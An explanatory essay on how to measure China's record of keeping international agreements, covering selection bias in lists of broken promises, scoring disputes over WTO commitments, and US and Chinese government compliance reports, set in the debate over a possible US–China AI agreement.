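# China's Record of Keeping Agreements: Selection Bias, Disputed Scoring and a Fair Base Rate for AI Agreements

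## The argument from China's record, and what a compliance rate is

China's record of keeping agreements is the evidence on how far China has done what it promised other governments in treaties, trade deals and joint statements by leaders. Commentators have long cited this record in disputes over trade and territory, and now cite it in the debate over whether the United States and China should sign an agreement on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues called on President Donald Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi Jinping, China's leader, on guardrails for the most advanced AI models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. The value of such an agreement depends heavily on whether China would keep it, and its past conduct is the obvious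 place to look.

### The argument and its premises

The simplest version of the argument is that China broke its promises on trade, territory and Hong Kong, so it would break a promise on AI. Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, made a version of it in Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024). Citing earlier dealings over nuclear technology, North Korea sanctions, public health and climate, they predicted that Beijing would sign AI agreements that hold back American companies "while itself breaching those, probably flagrantly". Defense One's *China's Credibility Problem*, an article from the time of the 2019 Hong Kong protests, lists the more usual examples (Hong Kong, the South China Sea, commercial hacking and the World Trade Organization) and concludes more generally that American officials will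 struggle to explain why the next deal should turn out differently. More recently, in *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), a set of short forecasts before a US–China summit, James Lewis remarked that none of China's past commitments had "particularly come to fruition", though he was speaking of the summit in general and not of AI.

The conclusion follows only if the record is accurate (China did make these promises and break them), the record is representative of what China does with its promises, and an AI agreement would be similar enough to the past cases for them to be a guide. Any one of these premises could be false even if the others are true.

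A list of broken promises can be inaccurate because some entries were never promises, or because nobody has shown that China broke them. In 2015 Xi said that "China does not intend to pursue militarization" of its artificial islands, and China later stationed missiles there. Defense One counts this as a broken promise, but a defender could answer that Xi stated an intention and promised nothing. De la Bruyère and Picarsic contrast China's new coal plants with its climate pledges, but they name no pledge that ruled the plants out. If enough entries have problems like these, the record is wrong even if the cases were chosen fairly.

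A list of breaches can also mislead even when every entry is right, because it leaves out the promises that were kept. This is selection bias, the error that arises when the cases counted differ systematically from those left out. There is some reason to think they differ here. According to the European Parliament's *China's compliance with selected fields of international law* (2021), a briefing for legislators, accusations against China tend to concern its territory and perceived security interests, as in Hong Kong and the South China Sea. The briefing also reports that on human rights and climate, China typically limits its commitments so that it does not formally breach them. A list drawn from territorial disputes is therefore a poor guide to China's conduct in general, but it may be a better guide to its conduct on AI. De la Bruyère and Picarsic maintain that the Chinese Communist Party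 treats AI as competitive and relevant to the military. If they are right, the security cases are the relevant ones for AI agreements.

Even if the record were complete and correct, the past agreements might not resemble an AI agreement. Several of the promises on the usual lists rested on little more than a leader's word, and an AI agreement would not have to. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) surveys tools that would let one government check whether another was following the rules. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would work without trust. If inspectors could catch cheating early, a history of unpoliced promises would be less useful for predicting the outcome.

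*AI Dialogue with China*, which the R Street Institute, a think tank, published a week before the Beijing summit of May 2026, holds that an outsider could not tell a compliant AI programme from one that broke the rules. Its case against signing says little about China's record and relies instead on great-power treaties on technology. Japan left the 1922 naval limits in 1934 and built freely, while the Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly built a huge arsenal of them. This comparison leads to the same advice as the argument from Chinese promises. Andy Browne's Semafor column, *China’s maritime playbook for AI* (2026), keeps to China but focuses on a single dispute, beginning with the ruling in The Hague against China's claims in the South China Sea.

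Miles Yu of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, offers a way around the problem of resemblance. Writing in The Washington Times (2025), Yu calls China a "serial, deliberate and structural violator" of agreements and traces the breaches to communist rule, under which the party stands above any law. Yu does not mention AI, but such a cause would affect agreements on any subject. Yu answers the objection that all countries violate treaties by saying that democracies do so differently, with courts that intervene, legislatures that investigate, and governments that pay penalties or withdraw openly. That comparison needs a count for democracies made in the same way. The legal scholars Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On compliance*, thought it unclear that democracies are more law-abiding, and cited a 1972 American case in which a federal appeals court held that Congress may denounce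 a treaty and that the other branches can do nothing about it.

### The opposite argument

Some people argue the opposite, that China keeps most of its agreements and so can be relied on to keep one about AI. Defense One reports that Chinese officials like to cite the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris climate accord as agreements that Beijing stuck to and Washington abandoned. The general idea has academic support too. *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons 1998), a survey of the research, records that even Hans Morgenthau, a leading sceptic about the power of international law, conceded that states had mostly observed it scrupulously over four centuries. Morgenthau attributed this to shared interests and the balance of power.

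The optimistic argument needs the same premises as the pessimistic one, and its weakest premise is that the kept agreements resemble the new one. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, explain why with a story about school orchestras. A school board member attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. She counts equally few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals do not matter. She has overlooked the likelihood that the orchestra with fewer rehearsals switched to easier music. States also choose which treaties to sign, and a state that signs only those it finds easy to keep will have an excellent compliance record.

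Downs and colleagues call the missing quantity depth, meaning how far a commitment requires a state to depart from what it would have done anyway. In their model, two states each begin with tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty to cut tariffs by 5 percent survives if each side can threaten to suspend cooperation for two periods after a violation. Deeper cuts give both sides more reason to cheat and need longer punishments, and in this example even a threat to end cooperation for good cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. An AI agreement that required China to hold back work it badly wanted to do would be deep, so a long history of keeping shallow agreements would be weak evidence that China would keep it.

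### The terms, with a borrowed ladder

To see what the two sides are arguing about, suppose a neighbour has borrowed tools from you twenty times, each time promising to return the tool by a certain day. Now she asks to borrow your car.

Each promise is a commitment, meaning a specific undertaking that you can check against what she later does. Between states, a commitment may or may not be legally binding. Returning the ladder on Sunday as agreed is compliance, whatever her motive and even if she no longer needed it. Failing to return it by then is a breach. If you remember "Sunday" and she remembers "next Sunday", with nothing in writing and nobody neutral to ask, you have only an alleged breach.

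Two of the twenty loans are not due yet. The denominator is the other eighteen, which came due and which she could have kept or broken. She returned three tools late, so the base rate, meaning the share of comparable past commitments that she broke, is three out of eighteen, or about 17 percent. You can use that as a starting estimate for the car.

The same history can give very different base rates, depending on which past commitments you count as comparable to the new one. Those commitments are your reference class. Suppose four of the eighteen loans were expensive power tools, and two of the three late returns were among them. If you decide that a car is more like a power drill than a rake, your reference class shrinks to those four loans and the base rate rises to 50 percent. If you decide the car is more like the other fourteen loans, the base rate falls to 7 percent.

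### Breaches divided by commitments that came due

For a state, the formula is the same:

breach rate = breaches ÷ commitments that came due

The compliance rate is 100 percent minus the breach rate, so a breach rate of 17 percent means a compliance rate of 83 percent. The calculation is simple, but deciding what to count is difficult.

Breaches are hard to count because governments often write agreements loosely, sometimes because they can't agree on anything more precise. Simmons reports that most researchers admit the difficulty of judging whether a given policy amounts to compliance. Texts permit a range of readings, states act ambiguously or delay on purpose, and outsiders often cannot see what happened. The standard definition, which Simmons takes from the political scientist Oran Young, also leaves room for judgment, because it says a violation occurs when behaviour departs "significantly"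 from what the rule prescribes. An AI agreement could easily have the same weakness. Kevin Allison, one of the forecasters in Lewis and colleagues, observes that the two governments define "risk" differently, and that Beijing's overriding concern is protecting the Party. Each government could then honestly read a joint promise to reduce AI risk in its own way from the day it was signed.

The Scoring of vague commitments can change a state's breach rate a lot. For example, a state might clearly keep four of ten commitments that came due and clearly break two, with the other four worded so vaguely that lawyers disagree about them. The breach rate is 20 percent if those four count as kept, 60 percent if they count as broken, and 33 percent if they are left out. The rate therefore depends heavily on the scorekeeper, meaning the government, tribunal, institution or researcher that decides whether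 a state kept a commitment, and between states there is usually no neutral scorekeeper.

The denominator is, if anything, harder to define. Simmons writes that it is "far from clear" how to construct one for states' compliance with standing rules. China's entry into the World Trade Organization might count as one agreement, or as many separate promises on subsidies, export limits, intellectual property and so on. Compliance with a ban is also hard to count, because a state complies every day by doing nothing, and few people would record that.

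Chayes and Chayes cite two widely different counts of American commitments. One study found 10,189 US treaties and international agreements between 1789 and 1979. The political scientist Robert Keohane reviewed two hundred years of American foreign relations and identified only forty "theoretically interesting" cases, in which a commitment was inconvenient and there was a serious question whether to comply. Suppose Washington broke only twenty commitments, all among those forty. It would have broken 50 percent of the inconvenient commitments but about 0.2 percent of all its agreements. The forty look like the better denominator for predicting conduct under a demanding AI agreement, but they are harder to assemble because somebody has to judge which commitments were inconvenient.

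The compliance rate also depends on when long commitments are counted. China promised Hong Kong autonomy for fifty years from 1997, so a critic can declare the promise broken in any year, but nobody can declare it fully kept until 2047. A count that adds each long promise only once its outcome is settled will therefore include breaches early and successes late, which makes the state look worse than it is. Counting year by year avoids this but turns one promise into fifty. The formula also leaves out withdrawals under a treaty's own exit clause, because they are generally not breaches, even though a partner who was relying on the treaty still loses it.

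Chayes and Chayes concluded from problems like these that the general level of compliance with international agreements is "inherently unverifiable by empirical procedures". They saw "states mostly comply" and "states comply when it suits them" as assumptions that people bring to the evidence. That seems right about agreements in general, but it does not rule out a rate for a defined set of commitments under a stated coding rule, meaning a written rule for scoring conduct as, for example, kept, partly kept or broken. Such a rate holds only for that set and rule, and a bare claim that China keeps or breaks "most" of its agreements specifies neither.

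### Good faith, the spirit of a deal, and effect

Some of the disagreement over China's record arises because people use "compliance" to mean different things. Here it refers only to a government's conduct, while good faith refers to its intention. A government may sincerely try to meet a target and miss it, or may cynically meet one because doing so happened to require no sacrifice. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires states to perform their treaties in good faith, so the law does not wholly separate conduct from intention, but conduct is easier to observe.

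People who make the pessimistic argument disagree about whether intention matters. Yu's argument depends on it, because he claims that China signs to gain an advantage and plans to discard the obligation later. Defense One treats intention as secondary because the result for Washington is the same. That is reasonable for a partner who has already been let down, but less so for someone designing the next agreement. Chayes and Chayes hold that compliance problems very often do not come from a deliberate decision to cheat. If that is true of China's failures, clearer wording and technical help might prevent many of them, but if the failures were calculated, the next agreement would need inspection and penalties.

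A state can also break the spirit of an agreement by keeping to its words while defeating what the other side thought it was getting. This may explain how the European Parliament's briefing could describe China as careful not to breach its climate commitments formally while de la Bruyère and Picarsic wrote of "false climate promises". Both descriptions can be true if the commitments were modest and others hoped for more. The definition used here counts only the commitment, which makes scoring possible but favours states that negotiate cautiously.

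Compliance also does not show that an agreement achieved its purpose. Chayes and Chayes give the example of the international whaling convention, whose members complied fully with the quotas its commission set while the whale population crashed, because the quotas were too high. An AI agreement could also fail despite full compliance if it limited the wrong thing. Nor does compliance show that an agreement changed what a state did, since the state might have behaved identically without it, which is again the question of depth.

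The evidence on China's record comes from published lists of broken promises, government compliance reports, rulings by trade panels and tribunals, detailed studies of single agreements, physical monitoring, and datasets that score many commitments by the same rule.

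## Lists of broken promises and what they leave out

Commentators and think tanks usually present China's record as a list of broken promises. Such a list can show how often China breaks its promises only if the compiler chose the entries by a rule that would also have included promises it kept.

### How three lists choose their cases

Miles Yu's December 2025 column in The Washington Times has the widest range of examples. Besides Hong Kong and the World Trade Organization (WTO), Yu cites the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, border agreements in which China pledged restraint towards India, and the refugee and torture conventions, which forbid states to send people back to persecution or torture. Yu gives no rule for choosing these cases and does not count kept promises. Yu says the pattern holds across "every major domain", but a state that kept nearly all its promises could still have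 a bad case or two in each domain. Yu writes that China tends to "comply selectively", which implies that it keeps some promises, but Yu does not say how many.

Defense One's 2019 list has only four entries. One is commercial hacking. In September 2015, Xi said that he and President Barack Obama had agreed not to engage in or knowingly support online theft of intellectual property. Within months, private security firms reported that hackers backed by Beijing had violated the accord. Defense One first says the four areas "stand out", but later gives a better reason for choosing them: several were test cases for whether summits and deals between leaders could manage US–China relations. That suggests a clear reference class, the promises that Chinese leaders have made to American presidents. Somebody could count how many of those China kept, but Defense One does not, and it sets aside "the merits"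 of China's claim to have kept the Iran and Paris agreements.

The most thorough list comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. ITIF's *False Promises* (2015) documented promises that China made on joining the WTO "and then failed to fully deliver on". *False Promises II* (Ezell 2021) updated the list as China neared its twentieth year of membership. Ezell explains that listing every failure would take too long, and so examines the 12 "highest-level, most-important" ones. This gives the list a selection rule, but one that chooses only among failures. A table then shows whether China has lived up to each of 15 commitments. The answer is "No" for all 15, because the table covers only "WTO commitments China has failed to fully meet", as its title states.

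Some of these entries are well documented. China promised to open its market for processing card payments by 2006. The United States won a WTO case over it in 2012, but China did not take the steps that let foreign firms apply for licences until 2017, and none had secured one by January 2020. Other entries look more like predictions than promises, such as the claim that state-owned firms would shrink as a share of the economy. Ezell writes that joining the WTO "was supposed to" reduce their role, and that "observers suggested" subsidies would fall dramatically, but doesn't show that China promised either. Ezell also recommends that Washington bring a "non-violation" case, a WTO complaint against measures that upset a partner's reasonable expectations without explicitly violating the treaty. This is a sensible legal strategy if WTO rules don't cover many of China's policies, but then those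 policies are not breaches of the rules.

This matters because Ezell goes beyond saying that China failed in these areas and concludes that it "by and large has not lived up to its commitments". That is a claim about the share of commitments broken, which a list of failures cannot support.

### The favourable verdicts

Pascal Lamy, who negotiated China's entry for the European Union and later led the WTO, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. China Daily's *WTO chief* (2011) reports a speech at Sichuan University that year in which Lamy gave China an "A-plus" for its first decade, while adding that it had not applied the rules "100 percent". The grade came with no list or count of commitments. Lamy had given China Daily (2006) his basis for a similar verdict, saying that all the WTO's members had reviewed China's performance and that their governments' comments were good overall, despite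 worries about intellectual property and manufacturing subsidies. He seems to have held the same view in December 2018, judging by the headline of CEIBS's *China Doesn’t Cheat on Trade, Says Former WTO Director-General* (2018), a report of a talk at the Shanghai business school where he was a professor.

In *News Flash for US* (2019), Zhou Xiaoming, a former Chinese diplomat who took part in the accession talks, points out that China cut its average tariff from 15.3 percent to 9.5 percent by the end of 2010, as promised, and opened 150 service sectors after promising 120. Zhou concludes that China "has fulfilled all of its commitments" and that American critics measure it against their own expectations.

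The complaint about expectations is fair for parts of Ezell's list, but Zhou leaves out commitments that China did make. Zhou says that China never committed to reforming state-owned firms, but Ezell quotes the report on China's accession, in which the government undertook not to influence those firms' commercial decisions, directly or indirectly. Ezell also quotes a legally binding paragraph in which China promised not to make investment conditional on the transfer of technology. Zhou cites as evidence of compliance that the United States "has not sued China at the WTO" for breaking its promises, but the payments case was one such suit.

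Zhou and Ezell both cite Charlene Barshefsky, who led the American side in the accession talks. Zhou reports that she called China's overall compliance outstanding, while Ezell quotes her saying in 2010 that China's industrial policies raised an "almost theological" question about "the rules as they exist". The two remarks are compatible, because China could have kept most of what it signed while pursuing policies that the rules' drafters had not anticipated.

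Timing may also explain some of the disagreement. Ezell concedes that China may have opened its markets somewhat in its first decade of WTO membership, but says it began reversing the reforms after Xi took power. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), usually a severe critic, has written that by 2006 China "had taken steps to implement the last of its key WTO commitments". Those steps may not have completed the implementation, but no row in Ezell's table reflects them.

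Suppose we accept both Ezell's list of 15 failures and Zhou's examples of kept promises. If we count Zhou's tariff cuts as one kept promise and the service sectors as another, China broke 15 of 17 commitments, or 88 percent. If we instead count each of the 120 promised service sectors separately, it broke 15 of 136, or 11 percent. Neither figure is a serious estimate (Ezell disputes China's record in several of those sectors), but the gap between them shows that the number of failures means little by itself.

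### From a promise to a famous breach

A promise becomes a famous breach only if it counts as a commitment, it comes due, the state breaks it, somebody detects the breach, others publicise it, and the public remembers it. Cases drop out at every step, and those that remain are not a random sample.

The choice of what to count as a commitment can distort the record in either direction. *China's Entry into the WTO* (2023), a book chapter, attributes the American view that accession failed partly to the many expectations people attached to it, including national security concerns. A compiler who counts those expectations, or Xi's remark about the Spratly Islands, as commitments will find more breaches. One who, like Zhou, counts only the commitments that suit China will find fewer.

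To count as broken, a commitment must also have come due. The card payments promise had a date, but China's undertaking to join the WTO's agreement on government procurement is harder to score, because Ezell says only that China committed to move swiftly and cites no deadline. China submitted its sixth revised offer in 2019, and the other parties found it inadequate. After almost 20 years, it is reasonable to call that a failure, but a defender can still say that negotiations are under way.

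Whether China broke a commitment may depend on how its conduct is classified. China agreed to open "computer and related services" to foreign firms, but it treats cloud computing as a telecommunications service, a category in which it kept much more freedom to restrict foreign firms. Ezell counts the restrictions on cloud firms as a failure, but they are an alleged breach until a neutral judge rules on the classification.

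Some breaches never come to light, which makes China's record look better than it is. According to Ezell, Chinese officials often demand technology orally because they know that written demands would contravene China's commitments. Ezell also describes an executive at a large American company who threatened a Chinese minister with a WTO case. The minister replied that the company would lose its right to sell in China, and the company dropped the matter. If many companies stay silent for this reason, the governments whose reviews Lamy relied on would have heard too few complaints, and the A-plus would have been too generous.

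Kept promises are much less likely to get attention than broken ones. Nobody files a complaint about a kept promise, and a tariff cut made on time gets a day of news coverage at most.

### What people notice and remember

Research on news and memory suggests that broken agreements get more publicity than kept ones and are remembered more. *Negativity drives online news consumption* analysed headlines from Upworthy, a website known for viral stories. Across 105,000 stories, each additional negative word in a headline raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, according to Macmillan Learning, a textbook publisher. The effect per word is small, but it gives editors who watch click rates a steady reason to prefer bad news. The preference is not limited to Americans. *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news* measured bodily responses to real video news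 in 17 countries and found stronger reactions to negative stories overall, though individuals differed considerably.

Ezell's report for ITIF includes the concession about China's first decade in the WTO, but ITIF's press release, *20 Years After Joining, China Still Shirks WTO Commitments* (2021), leaves it out. A journalist who read only the release would find eight failures and a set of policy demands, including an end to China's permanent normal trade status.

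In their classic paper *Availability* (1973), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, they played people a recording of 39 names. Some recordings had the names of 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. Listeners who tried to write down the names recalled an average of 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the less famous ones. Another 99 listeners judged whether their recording had more men or more women, and 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

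A reader who has heard of Hong Kong and the South China Sea, but not of any tariff schedule, is in a similar position to those listeners. Ebersole and colleagues (2016) successfully repeated a different Tversky and Kahneman experiment with about 2,900 participants, who judged whether letters appear more often in the first or third position of words.

In *Bad World*, Johnson and Tierney (2019) take the finding that bad information carries more weight than good and apply it to relations between states. They argue that people favour negative information about other actors and positive information about themselves. If so, Americans who compile lists of broken promises will tend to overstate China's breaches and understate America's, while Chinese compilers will do the reverse. *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of the US public, tested part of this idea. Respondents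 saw it as credible evidence of hostility when another state mobilised a small part of its army, but did not see it as conciliatory when the state withdrew even a large part.

The tendency of bad news to lower trust more than good news raises it has limits. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) examined it using surveys about nuclear power and food safety, and found that people's initial trust mattered as well as the type of news. A breach may therefore matter less to someone who already trusts Beijing than to a sceptic. None of these studies asked people to estimate how many treaties a state had broken, so they indicate the direction of the bias in lists of breaches but not its size.

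### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose a state has broken 40 of the 400 commitments that have come due, a true breach rate of 10 percent. Outsiders detect 20 of the breaches, and 10 of those become famous. The public also notices two of the 360 kept promises.

| What the observer counts | Broken | Kept | Apparent breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|
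| Everything that came due | 40 | 360 | 10% |
| Detected breaches, with the rest presumed kept | 20 | 380 | 5% |
| Cases the public has heard of | 10 | 2 | 83% |

A critic working from famous cases would report a breach rate of 83 percent, more than eight times the true rate. A defender who divides the detected breaches by all the commitments would report 5 percent, half the true rate, because 20 undetected breaches are counted as kept commitments. The bias can therefore run in either direction, even when the critic and the defender are both honest and are assessing the same state.

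To see where the 83 percent comes from, it helps to use odds, meaning breaches divided by kept promises:

odds among known cases = true odds × (share of breaches that become famous ÷ share of kept promises that the public notices)

The true odds of a breach are 40 to 360, or 1 to 9. A quarter of the breaches become famous (10 of 40), but only about 0.56 percent of the kept promises do (2 of 360), so a breach is 45 times as likely to get attention. Multiplying 1/9 by 45 gives odds of 5 to 1, which means breaches make up 83 percent of the famous cases.

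With the same levels of attention, a state that broke only 2 percent of its commitments would appear to have broken 48 percent, and a state that broke half would appear to have broken 98 percent. Judging states by famous cases therefore makes a fairly reliable state look bad and barely distinguishes a mediocre one from a terrible one. A list that leaves out all kept promises is worse, because any state with at least one breach would appear to have broken 100 percent.

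If all 10 famous breaches are real, the state broke at least 10 of its 400 commitments, or 2.5 percent. Calculating even this minimum rate requires a count of all its commitments.

### The case for counting only grave breaches

Critics who list China's broken promises have a good reason not to count every promise equally. A government deciding whether to sign an agreement cares about how much harm a breach would do, and tariff cuts made on time don't offset the loss of Hong Kong's autonomy. These critics can also argue that breaches are concentrated where a state's core interests are at stake, so if AI is a core interest for Beijing, its record on routine promises is irrelevant to an AI agreement.

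The argument from harm is sound but incomplete, because the expected damage from signing an agreement is the probability of a breach multiplied by the damage a breach would do. A grave breach in the past helps estimate the damage. It helps estimate the probability only if grave commitments are more likely to fail, and finding that out requires counting the grave commitments that China kept. The existing lists don't select strictly for harm anyway, since one of Ezell's 15 rows concerns the distribution of foreign films.

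The claim about clustering is stronger, and if it is right, the 10 percent breach rate in the worked example could be misleading. Suppose that 40 of the 400 commitments touched core interests and that the state broke 20 of those, along with 20 of the other 360. The breach rate would be 50 percent for core commitments and about 6 percent for the rest. Anyone who used the overall 10 percent to predict compliance with a core commitment would badly underestimate the risk, and the alarmed list-maker would be much closer. If instead 200 of the commitments touched core interests and the state broke the same 20, the core rate would be 10 percent, no different from the rest, yet a list of the 20 core breaches would look identical in both cases.

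A European Parliament briefing partly supports this defence, finding that accusations against China concentrate on security and sovereignty. It adds that China has carefully avoided making commitments in those areas and has often attached reservations ruling out international arbitration. If China has made few core commitments, even a handful of serious breaches could be a high rate. However, the briefing's summary gives no count, so this remains a plausible guess.

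The briefing describes trade and investment agreements as a notable exception to China's caution about arbitration, which is so central to these agreements that China could not avoid it. The WTO appears on all three lists, perhaps partly because outsiders can bring cases there and win them. That would make China's trade breaches easier to detect than its other breaches, but not more common.

The briefing's view that China typically avoids formal breaches conflicts with Yu's human rights charge that China returns people to persecution after accepting a binding duty not to. "Typically" allows for exceptions, and the duty Yu cites is specific enough for a researcher to check compliance case by case. If Yu is right, China has sometimes broken the letter of its commitments despite drafting them cautiously.

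The briefing's account suggests that China would be more likely to refuse or weaken a demanding clause in an AI agreement than to sign it and cheat. A specific promise to accept inspection would then be encouraging, because China could have left it out. But a state that signs cautiously may still break its promise if its interests change later. China agreed to Hong Kong's autonomy in 1984 and ratified the law of the sea convention in 1996, and both commitments became inconvenient as it grew stronger. Interests in AI could change much faster.

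## Compliance reports written by governments

Section 421 of the US–China Relations Act of 2000 requires the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) to report to Congress every year on whether China complies with the commitments it made on joining the WTO, including any it made to the United States alone. USTR has to examine the whole of this record, whereas commentators who list China's broken promises choose their own cases. USTR can also call on other government agencies and on American officials posted in China, so it has better access to evidence than a think tank. But it negotiates with China and brings cases against it, so it has an interest in what the report concludes.

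### How USTR prepares its report

USTR's *2018 Report to Congress On China's WTO Compliance* (2019) describes how the office gathers evidence. A subcommittee assesses China's efforts to comply. Its members come from USTR, the Commerce, State, Agriculture and Treasury departments, the patent office and other agencies. They work with American officials posted in China, including customs and intellectual property specialists, who keep in regular contact with American companies and Chinese ministries.

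USTR also asks the public for comments. *Request for Comments and Notice of Public Hearing Concerning China's Compliance* (2026), published on 18 August, set a 17 September deadline for comments of up to 30 pages and announced a hearing on 30 September with five minutes for each speaker. The dates can change, as when *Postponement of Public Hearing Concerning China's Compliance With WTO Commitments* (2025) put off the hearing planned for 7 October 2025. The resulting edition appeared in March 2026.

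The 2026 notice invites comments on China's compliance in areas ranging from import rules to legal reform, so a company could report that China had kept its tariff promises. But USTR specifically asks for "unresolved compliance issues" and makes no similar request about commitments that China has met.

People with a grievance also have the most reason to submit comments. One example is a September 2026 letter from the Council for Innovation Promotion (C4IP), a coalition that campaigns for strong intellectual property rights. The letter, *2026 China WTO Compliance Report* (2026), urges USTR to prioritise China's "persistent shortcomings" in protecting intellectual property. It complains, among other things, that Chinese courts set worldwide licence fees for patents that a technical standard depends on, such as those in wireless devices. C4IP calls this a "concern", which may or may not be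 a breach. Two days after the date set for the hearing, The Star's *US criticises China’s WTO compliance as industry groups mount complaints* (2026) reported that a senior American trade official had accused Beijing of targeting entire industrial sectors for global dominance.

Some companies with serious complaints probably never submit them because they fear Chinese retaliation, which Ezell described and USTR also reports in the 2018 edition. Companies can mark information as confidential, but the 2026 rules also require them to file a public version with the submitter's name on it. The comments are therefore biased in two directions, because they contain too little praise and also too few complaints from the companies most exposed to Beijing.

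USTR called China's record of complying with WTO rules "poor" in the 2018 edition of its report. It used the same word in later editions, according to two summaries by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *U.S. Still Working on New Tools to Deal with China Problems* and *Predatory Chinese Trade Practices May Require Extra WTO Responses, USTR Says*. USTR publishes no overall score and no count of the commitments that China has kept, so "poor" could mean that China broke a tenth of its commitments or half of them. It is also hard to compare China with other members, because USTR (2026) lists WTO commitment reports on only two countries, China and Russia.

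The report's layout has also become less useful for counting commitments. More than a hundred pages of the 2018 edition cover China's commitments by subject, under headings such as tariffs, customs valuation and retail services. A researcher could have used these to start building a denominator. The detailed part of the March 2026 edition is about fifty pages long and is titled "Specific Trade Concerns", so it has no obvious place for commitments that raise no concern.

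### Broken rules and an unwelcome economic model

USTR makes two different complaints in these reports. One is that China breaks WTO rules, and the other is that it still has a state-led economy, which other members expected it to give up.

The 2018 edition lists five unfulfilled commitments as "a small sampling". WTO rulings support the entries on card payments and on limits to raw material exports, but others are harder to score. For example, China repeatedly promised to review new farm biotechnology products in a "timely, ongoing and science-based manner", and USTR says that it reviews them slowly and without a scientific basis. That may be true, but the promise as USTR describes it has no deadline, so a scorer has to judge how long a review can take before it breaks the promise.

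USTR complains that China's economic model does not meet the expectations that came with joining the WTO. In the 1994 declaration that founded the WTO, governments said that their economies would take part in world trade on the basis of "open, market-oriented policies" as well as the agreed commitments. USTR infers from this that membership requires more than obeying the rules. It adds that China agreed to special safeguards against its exports, and to ten years of special reviews, because other members believed that it was still moving towards a market economy. China then kept its state-led system, which USTR describes as "of more serious concern" than the breaches of rules.

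The argument is a reasonable complaint about a bargain that went wrong, but like some of Ezell's entries, it doesn't show that China broke a commitment. USTR partly concedes this when it writes that many of China's policies "often evade WTO disciplines". Section 421 calls for a report on commitments, so a reader who wants to know how often China breaks them has to exclude a large part of each edition. That part is still useful to someone drafting a new agreement, because it shows where the wording of the last one failed to cover what the other side cared about.

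USTR attributes the "vast majority of the harm" that China does to other WTO members to the daily effect of China's state-led economy, rather than to its "periodic non-compliance with existing WTO rules", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of one edition of the USTR report. The summary is undated but most likely covers the 2023 edition, because it mentions American action on outbound investment, which President Joe Biden ordered in August 2023. Asia News Network's *US report ignores China’s role in global trade* (2024) says the 2023 edition was released in February 2024.

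"Periodic" suggests that even one of China's harshest official critics thinks it keeps many of its WTO commitments. But the sentence is about harm, and many small breaches could together do less damage than China's subsidies and state-owned firms. Without a count from USTR, we can't derive a breach rate from the sentence.

The emphasis on China's economic model has continued through changes of president. When the Biden administration released the 2024 edition, Katherine Tai, then the Trade Representative, said that China's approach "runs counter to the norms and principles" of the WTO, which are broader than its rules (USTR, 2025). The *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (USTR, 2026), released in March 2026 under the second Trump administration, has the same emphasis. Its executive summary has about one page on "China's Record as a WTO Member", three on "Anticompetitive Behavior"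 and six on "China's Non-Market Economy". In the main text, the assessment of China's compliance record begins with about three pages on "Adoption of Market-Oriented Principles", followed by about two on the rules themselves. The headings also include labour and China's social credit system, two subjects that the WTO agreements barely address.

### China's reports on the United States

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) has published its own annual report on American compliance with WTO rules since 2023. The third edition, *2025年美国履行世贸组织规则义务情况报告*, whose English title is *2025 Report on WTO Compliance of the United States*, came out on 17 October 2025. Knolle reports for Reuters that it assesses American conduct in 11 areas.

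Both governments' reports give a general verdict followed by specific concerns. MOFCOM puts its verdict in the headings, where it calls the United States a wrecker of the multilateral trading system, a unilateral bully, a manipulator of double standards in industrial policy and a disrupter of global supply chains. Its specific concerns begin with President Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs. MOFCOM (2025) says these reports rest on "an objective assessment", but its explanation of the 2025 edition mentions no call for comments and no hearing. USTR has a more open process, but its language can be nearly as harsh. In the 2018 edition, USTR calls China "a particularly bad actor" in its use of anti-dumping duties and similar measures.

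Readers can also learn little about changes in American conduct from MOFCOM's labels. Cai's *China lashes out at US 'double standards' at the WTO* reported that in August 2023 MOFCOM had already called the United States a "destroyer of the multilateral trading system" in the first edition. When Washington later imposed reciprocal tariffs on most of the world, MOFCOM had no stronger label left. USTR's repeated use of "poor" similarly can't show whether China's compliance is getting better or worse.

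Each government can identify flaws in the other's method. Caixin Global's *Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Allegations of ‘Poor’ WTO Compliance* (2019) reports MOFCOM's objections that USTR judged China by American law and accused it of things that went beyond its commitments. The second objection is fair when applied to the chapters on China's economic model. The first is partly fair, because USTR based its findings on forced technology transfer on an investigation under the US Trade Act, but much of the edition concerns WTO rules and rulings. MOFCOM later complained that Washington had ignored China's "great achievements" in fulfilling its commitments, according to The Standard's *China says US made false accusations in report on WTO compliance*. That criticism is also fair, because the report doesn't count kept promises. But MOFCOM's explanation of its own 2025 report doesn't name any obligation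 that the United States has met.

Both governments also tend to judge outside bodies by whether the findings help their case. On 30 January 2026, a WTO panel ruled for China in a dispute over American clean-energy tax credits. MOFCOM (2026) praised the ruling as "objective and impartial", while USTR (2026) said it showed that existing WTO rules were inadequate. When the United States wins, USTR cites the rulings as evidence against China. MOFCOM accused the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, of "biased sample selection" after it published a report on Chinese industrial subsidies in 2026, according to *China says OECD report findings on industrial subsidies one-sided, arbitrary* (闫 2026).

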